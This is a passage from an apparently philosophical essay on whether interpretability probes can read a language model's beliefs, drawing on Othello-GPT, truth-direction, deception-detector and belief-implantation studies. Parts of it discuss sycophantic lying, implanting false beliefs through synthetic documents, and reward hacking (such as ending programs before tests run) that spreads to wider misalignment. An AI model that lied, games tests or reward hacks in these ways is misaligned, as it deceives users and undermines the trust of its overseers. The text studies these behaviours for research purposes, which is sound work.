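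Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can capture this pattern. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the model represents the information linearly, if the probe is trained to predict the wrong categories.

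Both teams also edited the activations. Li and colleagues changed them until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. Later layers therefore use these activations as information about the board, which a probe's accuracy alone would not show.

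Still, the board does not fully explain Othello-GPT's predictions. Late in the game, the model often arrives at the legal moves at an earlier layer than the probe needs to read the full board correctly. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may use simpler rules. Editing the model's internal board still changes its predictions at this stage, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

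Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding beyond one small model. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT bears on the holism objection because it has a detailed, usable representation of the board but no desires, unless we count predicting legal moves as something it wants. It was trained on random moves, so nothing in its training rewarded winning. On the constitutive reading, this lack of desires means that the representation is not a set of beliefs.

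### From the Othello board to true and false

Othello-GPT needs to represent the board to predict legal moves, but it is less obvious that a model trained on ordinary text needs a general representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark looked for such a representation in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also included negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

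In the two larger models, the activations for true and false statements about a single topic formed visibly separate clusters. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. In the smallest model, activations for number comparisons clustered by superficial features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".

The truth probes were detecting more than how likely a text was. The most likely text is often false. Given "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the largest model rates France as the most likely country. The correlation between the truth of a statement and its probability was 0.95 for ordinary translations but −0.89 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some datasets where probability does not track truth. The truth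 probes might still have been detecting what people commonly believe, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot rule this out using simple, uncontroversial statements.

Negation also caused trouble for truth probes. Several teams found that a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" failed on statements containing "not". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. Call them G, for general truth, and P, for polarity. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. We can then write the part of the activation that carries truth roughly as:

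t × G + t × s × P

True and false affirmative statements differ along G + P, and negated ones along G − P, where G is the part of the difference that both kinds of statement share and P is the part that negation reverses. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns G + P. It gives a true negated statement a score of (G + P) · (G − P), which equals the squared length of G minus the squared length of P. If P is longer than G, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. We can isolate G by training on both kinds of statement, and a probe built this way distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

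Asked about *Truth is Universal*, Bürger conceded that G might itself be a combination of other features. If so, the probe could fail on texts where those features don't occur together, even though it worked on new topics and new kinds of statement.

### How general are truth directions?

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. More recently, Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the two-direction structure was temporary. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers G dominated. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements got negated ones almost completely backwards in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in later layers.

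Probes at layer 7 and at a later layer would therefore give opposite answers about whether this model believes that Paris is not in Australia. The later reading seems more trustworthy here, because the model has not finished processing the sentence at layer 7. However, no single layer is best for every belief. Simple facts become readable early and arithmetic much later, so an observer who fixed one layer in advance would misread or miss some of the model's beliefs.

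Probes have more serious problems with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations carried information about whether the statements were true. But a probe trained on the same kind of statement with only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city statements, barely better than guessing. For statements with three arithmetic operations, even probes trained on such statements did poorly.

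The models in these tests had at most 9 billion parameters. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3, which has 70 billion, and found that probes generalized much better. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes were little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

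Ying and colleagues describe these changed answers as sycophantic lies and take the model's original answer as what it really believed. But the model may have changed its mind rather than lied, as people often do when they hear that a mathematician disagrees with them. The result does show that a probe can generalise across most kinds of truth and still miss a difference in the activations, because a probe trained on these cases could detect them almost perfectly. Post-training seems to contribute to the failure. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the version of the model without post-training, compared with 0.62 in the finished chat model.

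When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets, it did well on every one. This fits an earlier finding by Liu, Chen and colleagues, who used more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Ying and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. By repeating this, they found five directions at right angles to each other that each separated true from false statements in every domain. They also found directions that worked for only one kind of truth.

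This helps explain why some researchers report a universal truth direction and others report that none exists. It also makes it harder to say which reading is the model's belief. Directions at right angles to each other can agree on every statement in the probe's training data and disagree about a new one, in which case accuracy on that data would not help an observer choose between them.

Reducing belief to a single number from false to true is also a problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the direction that best identifies true statements with the one that best identifies false statements, averaged over 16 models. The two directions are not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one scale. A model's activation could therefore score low on both, as we might expect for a statement about a town that does not exist. A probe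 that reports only one probability might return 0.5 for that statement, which would look the same as a credence of 0.5 in a claim the model has a lot of information about.

### How a probe's reading depends on context

Truth directions also depend on what else is in the text. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes learned directions almost at right angles to each other, but different wordings of the question led to very similar directions. Adding a question also made the probes more general. For example, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred well to facts about cities, which it had not done without the question. One explanation is that a model assesses a statement more thoroughly when prompted to. If so, a probe applied to a bare statement may be reading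 an incomplete assessment.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether earlier sentences affect a probe's reading of a later one. In one example, the model reads that someone described a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and then reads that the children are wet. The probes' readings of the second sentence generally changed when the first came before it. When the researchers edited the activations for the first sentence along the truth direction, the reading for the second also tended to change. But contexts that should have made no difference, such as descriptions of unrelated pictures, often changed the readings too.

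A belief ought to respond to relevant evidence, so we should expect some change in a probe's reading across contexts. Someone trying to infer a model's desires should therefore probe the model in the same context in which it makes its choice. If adding an irrelevant sentence changes both the probe's reading and the model's choices, the model's credence may really be shifting, though irrationally. If only the reading changes, the probe is more likely picking up something other than the credence behind the choices.

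Schouten and colleagues also point out that a model could either treat an earlier sentence in the text as true or rely on its own estimate of whether it is true. People do both, since we can follow an argument from premises we reject. If a probe outputs 0.95 for "The children are wet", that may reflect what the model believes, or only what follows from the earlier sentence.

### Four things a successful probe might show

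Suppose a probe correctly predicts whether statements about drugs are true. This might show any of the following:

1. The information is decodable. Somebody with the right probe can recover it from the activations.
2. The model encodes it. The model has worked out for itself whether the statement is true, and represents the result as such.
3. The model represents someone else's belief, such as what doctors think about the drug.
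4. The model itself believes it.

Each of these can hold without the next. For example, anyone who knows the rules of Othello can decode the board from a complete list of the moves in a game, but the list does not encode the board.

Researchers use control tasks to test whether a probe's success shows more than decodability. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them while studying probes that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two results the probe's selectivity:

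selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Although the second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, its success is much weaker evidence about the model, because it could learn random labels almost as well as real ones.

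We could test a truth probe in a similar way by giving each country a random label and then labelling every statement about a city according to the country it mentions. If the probe predicted these labels nearly as well as it separated true from false statements, we should suspect that it was memorising.

Some researchers have criticised the design of Hewitt and Liang's controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real language, whereas the control task gives it the same label every time, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method whose accuracy on a control task was 74.48%, high enough that it counted as the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests suggested the opposite.

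A more important limitation is that selectivity only tests for memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes too strong a claim when it takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation encodes the property in question. For example, a probe that detects only how likely a text is would appear to be an excellent truth probe on ordinary Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95. It would also fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. Testing it on negated statements, where likely text tends to be false, would show that it does not detect truth.

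A good control therefore has to target the particular property that might be misleading the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. To check this, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

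Millière and Buckner (2026) stress in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that decoding shows only a correlation, even with good controls. To find out whether a model relies on the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. The Othello experiments did this, so they are better evidence of encoding than any accuracy score.

### Whose belief does the probe read?

Control tasks do not show whose point of view an encoded truth value belongs to. Suppose a model is given a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them to a coat pocket. To continue the story sensibly, the model must track both where the keys are and where Anna thinks they are. Schouten and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which linear probes could read both from a model's activations. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues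 (2025) also found representations of other people's beliefs, which improved with model size and further training. They used control tasks to rule out spurious correlations, but the representations were still sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

A truth probe is unlikely to detect Anna's belief instead of the model's own if its training data has no characters in it. The point of view of a text, or of people in general, is harder to rule out. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on empirical facts also worked on fictional statements, so they tended to classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. Nobody thinks the model believes that Frodo existed. If we say instead that it believes this happens in the book, then the probe is detecting whether a statement is correct by the standards of the relevant texts, not whether the model takes it to be literally true. *Probing the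 Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly distinguishes agreement with facts about the world from agreement with a context, which may be hypothetical or fictional.

A language model could plausibly develop a representation of truth even though it is trained only to predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and then, much later, developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. The direction helped it predict text, since a passage that already contains a false statement is more likely to contain another. But the same direction would be just as useful if it represented how reliable the author was.

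To tell these possibilities apart, we need statements for which they predict different results. Common misconceptions would distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what most people think, and false claims in otherwise accurate textbooks would distinguish it from one that tracks what a reliable author says. But a probe that picked out the truth every time might still be tracking what the best-informed people think.

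A geology student who rejects evolution might still learn the standard account of the fossil record well enough to answer any exam question about it. A perfect brain scan might find this accurate account encoded in detail. But if the student ignored the account when deciding where to dig for fossils, we would still say they don't believe it.

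## Whether a probe's training signal brings behaviour back in

A finished probe takes only activations as input, so it can give a reading before the model has said or chosen anything. This seems to support premise 2 of the argument from the inside, that a probe can read a model's information without relying on its choices. But to build a probe, researchers must choose and label training statements, write prompts, choose a layer and a scale, and decide how to judge whether the probe works. Any of these decisions could rely on the model's behaviour, or on an assumption about its beliefs or desires. If we needed to know a model's desires to build a probe for its beliefs, the probe could not help us find those desires.

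### Three sources of labels

Researchers use a probe because they don't already know which statements the model believes, so they can't label the training statements by belief. As a substitute, they label each statement by whether it is true, whether the model says it is true, or whether people judge it to be true. The table compares these labels for an imaginary model whose beliefs we stipulate. The model is misleading a user about the drug, and it has a false belief about the date of the battle.

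| Statement | Model's belief | Truth | Model's answer | Most people's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | True | True | True |
| This drug is safe with alcohol. | False | False | True | False |
| This obscure battle took place in 1712. | True | False | True | No opinion |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | False | False | False | True |

Using truth labels requires no assumption about the model's desires, but it does assume that the model believes the true statements in the training set and disbelieves the false ones. This assumption fails when the model is wrong, as it is about the battle. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. To forecast well, this person has to reverse the advice, so the forecasts depend entirely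 on it but contradict what the uncle believes. Training on truth labels can similarly teach a probe to contradict the model's beliefs, because it penalises the probe for accurately reporting a false one.

To avoid this, researchers try to use statements that the model has probably learned. They can judge this from how often a fact appears in ordinary text, or they can ask the model and keep only the statements it gets right. The second method uses the model's behaviour, but only to select statements.

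Researchers who use a model's own answers as labels assume that the model is trying to say what it believes, which is an assumption about its desires. The assumption is reasonable when the question is whether Paris is in France, but it fails for the drug. Ying and colleagues relied on this assumption to label sycophantic lies.

Labels like these can also be wrong if changing the prompt changes the model's belief. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to make Gemini identify itself correctly afterwards. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect, so they think the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than merely giving it an instruction to follow. If so, a researcher who labelled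 "I am Qwen" as a lie because Gemini normally gives a different answer would be training the probe on an incorrect label.

People's judgments are hard to avoid on subjects without an agreed answer. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and interpreted a probe's readings as the model's belief in each. But a model could also separate these statements by representing which ones people would find offensive. Factual datasets have a milder version of this problem. One that Levinstein and Herrmann used labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but not clearly correct. A probe for common belief would match that label better than a probe for truth.

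All three sources give the same answer about Paris. If researchers train a probe only on statements like this, it makes no difference which source they use, and they can avoid doubtful assumptions about what the model believes or wants. But they cannot tell from such statements which column of the table the probe has learned to predict.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tested what a probe learns in practice by rebuilding one designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as animals, companies and inventions. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, to check that the probes had not just learned about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added a seventh set of statements about capital cities. Their probes were 69% to 97% accurate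 on the topic left out of training, depending on the topic and layer.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, producing sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on scientific facts, and from 72–77% to 43–56% on companies. About half of the negated statements were true, so most of these probes did worse than guessing. Next, they added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy on the negated statements rose only to 53–60% for facts and 57–63% for companies.

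Later researchers largely solved this problem by separating general truth from polarity. Probing an early layer can also cause the problem, as Poulis and colleagues found in a newer model, but Levinstein and Herrmann probed three of the last nine layers of their model.

Their more general argument does not depend on negation. They list properties that coincide with truth, or nearly do, in the kind of data researchers use:

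- being true and commonly believed
- being true and easy to verify online
- being true and socially acceptable to assert
- being accepted by scientists
- being believed by some particular person

A probe that detected any of these rival properties would do well on the usual tests. Machine learning often has this problem. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to detect grass, and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. We can correct this by adding photographs of cows on beaches. To do the same for truth, we would need true statements that nobody can verify, and we could not label them. Even "France is hexagonal" is hard to label. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better training data can eliminate some of the rival properties, but they don't think it can eliminate all of them.

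Such a mistake could badly mislead us about a model's desires. Suppose a model steers customers away from its developer's car because it believes the car is unsafe. A probe for truths that are socially acceptable to assert might give a low reading for "This car is unsafe". We would then look for another explanation of the advice, and might conclude that the model wants a competitor to profit.

M R Bhandari and colleagues found a way to exclude many rival properties at once in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026). They sampled 32 answers from a model to each of thousands of trivia questions and compared each answer with a reference answer. They then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to detect whether that word was appropriate. They paired right answers with "True" and "False" equally often, and did the same for wrong answers,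 so the length or style of an answer could not help the probe.

These probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on one other set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another, across three small models. They did better than ordinary probes in five of the six comparisons, but the ordinary probes also read a different token, which may explain some of the difference. The method does not exclude every property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list. A probe for common belief could still succeed, because "true" is also the appropriate word after an answer that most people would accept.

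### Training a probe without labels

Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels by looking for readings that are confident and consistent across a pair of opposite answers. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on pairs of a sentence and its negation. The probes met the training objective almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the minimum because researchers decide afterwards which end of the scale to call true. In the last layer, the average reading was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. This happened even though the activations had been adjusted for each group's average to prevent it.

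Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the training objective does not favour knowledge over any other feature. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if not, and consider a probe that gives h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version. The two terms that training minimises are then:

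consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

The lowest possible training loss is zero, and a perfect detector of the letter z achieves it just as a perfect detector of truth does. Which feature a real probe finds depends on things other than the loss, such as how prominent the feature is in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive, and probes trained without labels classified the reviews well. But when they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was either positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead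 of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have been detecting whether the answer repeated the word used for her opinion.

A third experiment made that explanation less likely. Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies. She misclassified those on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers for new texts about companies, before she had given any opinion on them. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Probes trained with truth labels worked well in all the experiments, so labels help.

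Adding more rules of consistency would probably not solve the problem. If Alice's beliefs are coherent, a probe that reads them will satisfy the laws of probability as well as one that reads the model's own. Sadiekh and colleagues propose an extra check of this sort, which detects whether a probe accepts both a statement and its opposite, or rejects both. They add "Yes" and "No" to each statement, and compute:

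contradiction = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the readings for "Yes" are 0.92 and 0.14, and those for "No" are 0.08 and 0.86, the result is about 0.20. If the probe instead gives 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", the result is about 0.77. Replacing the word "not" with the meaningless "ttt" made the scores worse for models that had separated the statements well, which suggests that the probes were responding to more than an extra word. Still, a probe for what people find offensive could pass both tests.

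Researchers can also reintroduce truth labels when they choose a prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues got more accurate probes from one model by using a prompt that described a Professor Smith, who takes questions literally and avoids popular myths. If we prefer this prompt because it gives more accurate readings, we are assuming that the model believes the truth. But the prompt may instead have led the model to represent what a careful professor would say.

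### Choosing a layer and a scale

Researchers usually choose the layer where a probe is most accurate on statements held out from training. This assumes that a model's beliefs are in the layer where truth is easiest to read. The kind of probe they choose can also depend on which statements they test it on. For one of the models that Bhandari and colleagues studied, a simple difference-of-means probe scored 0.54 on held-out questions from the training dataset, while a more complex probe scored 0.79. On a different set of questions, the simple probe scored 0.67 and the complex one 0.57.

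The scale matters even more for inferring desires. Suppose a coding agent starts running its test suite when the total from a logistic probe for bugs reaches −3. The usual formula converts −3 to a probability of about 0.05, which implies that the agent values catching a bug about 20 times as much as skipping the tests. If we divided every total by 2.7 before converting it, the probe would rank all the code in the same order, so its AUROC would not change. But the original −3 would then convert to about 0.25, and the implied ratio would be about 4. We could not choose between the two scales by asking which makes the agent's testing look sensible, because we would have to assume how much the agent cares about bugs.

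Contrast-consistent search is particularly bad at recovering credences. If a probe gives 0.6 to one answer and 0.4 to its opposite, the confidence term in the training loss is 0.4² = 0.16. If it gives 0.99 and 0.01, the term falls to 0.0001. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, training therefore pushes the readings towards 0 and 1 whatever the model's credences are.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a better way to set the scale. They would tell the model that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones and that someone draws a ball at random, then label "The ball drawn is purple" as 0.4. With one purple ball in twenty, the label would be 0.05, which is in the range where small errors have the largest effect on inferred desires. This method does not rely on the model's choices, but it assumes that the model's credences match the chances in the prompt and that a scale set using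 urns will also work for bugs.

### Beliefs that researchers implant

To find out whether a probe tracks belief or truth, we need false statements that we know the model believes. Researchers can try to create these by synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as fact, and then train the target model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 such documents for each claim in *Believe It or Not*, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One of the false claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

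If this works, researchers know what the model believes from what they did to it and not from what it does. They are in the position of the behaviourists who knew that their rats were hungry because they had controlled the feeding. But they still have to check that the training worked, and Slocum and colleagues did so in three ways:

1. They tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
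2. They tested whether the belief survived pressure. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, and had another model argue with it.
3. They tested whether truth probes trained on ordinary statements classified the implanted claim as true.

Most of the implanted beliefs passed, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. When the researchers instead asserted a claim in the prompt, the model used it in other tasks but often abandoned it under pressure.

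Slocum and colleagues also tried to train probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible, which included all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended. But this success does not show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have relied on that difference.

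Smith and colleagues reply that implanting a belief does not avoid the problem of attributing one. We cannot assume the training worked, and checking it requires the same methods we would use for any other belief. Two of the three checks look at behaviour and involve assumptions about desire. For example, if a model sets a smart oven to 450°F, we conclude that it believes the implanted claim because we assume it wants the cake to turn out well. The third check uses a truth probe, so we cannot rely on it if we implanted the belief to test whether truth probes work.

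In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) explicitly use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes a claim. They trained a model to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions about claims it had not seen in training, the model behaved as if it believed them 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training. They then rewarded it for using the claims without mentioning the tag. This improved some of its scores, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

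They therefore added a check that uses neither truth labels nor the model's choices. It translates activations from the middle layers into the words they would tend to make the model produce, and measures how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" come up. These words came up often when the original model processed a false claim, but rarely when the newly trained model processed a false claim in the tag. This suggests that the newly trained model was not internally rejecting the claim. It is weaker evidence that the model believed the claim, since someone reading a novel does not keep thinking "false" either. One of the probes used by Slocum and colleagues partly relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which hints at something similar.

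An implanted belief can also pass the behavioural tests but lack effects that researchers expect of a real one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in a task, for example by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this in training can become harmful in unrelated situations, but telling them during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent that wider harm. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws.

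The model endorsed this idea when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a measure of misalignment, depending on the training run. Models without the implanted belief scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Perhaps the model believed the documents, but an older association between cheating and bad behaviour had more influence on what it learned. In a separate experiment, documents that created a new association did affect later learning as intended. A researcher who tested only what the model said and did before this training would have labelled the belief as successfully implanted, but might not have done so after also looking at its effect on later learning.

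Implanted beliefs therefore still depend on assumptions about behaviour, but the training documents provide evidence about the model's beliefs that does not come from its choices. This evidence is most useful for plausible claims, where behavioural tests and probes tend to support it.

### Calibrating a probe on easy cases

A probe's dependence on behaviour may be harmless if it is limited to easy cases. We can calibrate a thermometer by putting it in boiling water and marking the level of the mercury as 100°C. The thermometer can then measure the temperature of a bath, where nothing boils, because the boiling water only helped us set the scale. Similarly, researchers could train a probe on a model's answers to trivia questions without making the probe a measure of what the model says. "Calibration" here means setting an instrument's scale using known cases, not adjusting a probe until its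 probabilities match how often things happen.

If this defence works, researchers can assume one desire to discover another. They could assume that a model wants to answer trivia questions truthfully and use its answers to train a probe. They could then use the probe to read the model's credence that its code has a bug, and combine that credence with its decisions about testing to infer how much it cares about bugs, without having assumed anything about how much it cares. The defence shows only that using behaviour to train a probe does not make the probe's readings facts about behaviour. It does not refute the constitutive reading of the holism objection, on which a state may need the right connection with desire to be a belief at all.

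The defence works only if a probe calibrated on uncontested cases remains accurate on contested ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this even for thermometers. If we mark a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at the same two temperatures, they will disagree slightly in between, because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly. For a probe, the uncontested cases are like the statement about Paris, where the truth, the model's answer and people's judgment all agree. The contested cases, where these differ, include most of the cases in which we would want to know a model's desires.

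The evidence on transfer is mixed. Bhandari and colleagues tested transfer from one set of trivia to another, which is a fairly easy case. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary truths mostly failed on sycophancy. The best evidence for transfer comes from Slocum and colleagues, whose standard truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. These probes were therefore not simply tracking the truth, despite being trained on truth labels. But they gave similar results for claims that the researchers had only asserted in a prompt, and the model often gave up those claims under pressure. The documents used to implant the falsehoods also presented them as common knowledge, so the probes may still have been tracking what the model represents people as believing.

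Probes trained on different kinds of labels should also agree about contested cases. We could train one probe on truth labels, another on a model's answers when it has no apparent reason to mislead, and a third on the chances of drawing balls from urns. These labels would have different kinds of errors, so if the probes agreed about the drug, errors in any one set could not easily explain the agreement. Agreement about Paris would not be useful evidence, because the labels agree there too. Even if the probes agreed about the drug, they might all be detecting something other than belief that coincides with all three kinds of label.

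Training labels can make probes disagree. For one dataset, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest and then labelled true statements as lies, because the user would expect false ones. A probe trained on these labels scored an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rate false ones above true ones. Ying and colleagues also found that the angle between two probes' weights is a poor guide to how well one probe will work on the other's data. The angle explained 56% of the variation in performance, while a measure that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot explained 98%. Two probes can therefore have weights that point in quite different directions and still give similar readings, so researchers should compare their readings on the disputed cases.

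If the probes disagree, researchers need a way to decide which one to trust. Physicists eventually settled on a temperature scale by using the theory of heat, which relates temperature to other quantities such as work. The comparable theory for belief is largely about how beliefs combine with desires to produce action. So researchers who chose the probe whose readings best explained a model's actions would need to know something about what the model wants.

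## Theories on which a belief must guide action

A model's activations can carry information that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose a model reads "This drug is safe with alcohol", and two numbers in its activation, a and b, are each 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The later layers compute the log-odds of answering "safe" as 4a and don't use b. A probe that read only b would be perfectly accurate, but flipping b would not change the model's answer. Flipping a from 1 to −1 would cut the probability of "safe" from 98% to 2%.

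As long as a and b agree, no accuracy test can reveal that the probe is reading the wrong one. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this possibility for Othello-GPT, which might represent the board while a probe works out the board from other information that the model never uses. The error matters when a and b differ. Suppose an unusual prompt leaves a at 1 but changes b to −1. The model answers "safe" because of a, while the probe's reading is that the model believes the drug is unsafe. If we treat that reading as the model's belief, we will conclude that the model wants to mislead the user, when it has made an honest mistake.

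Many philosophers think a state is a belief only if it guides what the system does. They disagree about whether we can explain what this guidance is without mentioning desire, which matters to anyone who hopes to identify a system's beliefs before its desires.

### Ramsey's chicken and success semantics

Frank Ramsey gave an early version of the idea in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. He imagined a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. We could say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. The behaviour concerns poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and a waste of food if they aren't. More generally, Ramsey suggested that we might call something a belief that p if it consists of "actions for whose utility p is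 a necessary and sufficient condition". In symbols:

action A is a belief that p if and only if (A is useful ⇔ p)

Ramsey's definition mentions usefulness but not desire. Avoiding poison is useful to a chicken because of what it needs, whether or not it wants anything, so we could apply the definition without knowing the chicken's desires. But if the caterpillars live in long grass where foxes hide, avoiding the caterpillars is useful even when they are harmless. Under the definition, the chicken would then believe that either the caterpillars are poisonous or there are foxes nearby. To leave the foxes out of the belief, we have to say which benefit the behaviour is supposed to bring.

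Ramsey was more interested in beliefs that people express in words, which he thought consisted of words accompanied by a feeling of belief. Even for these beliefs, he thought the causes and especially the effects are what matter. He warned that no single action always follows from believing p, and that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances.

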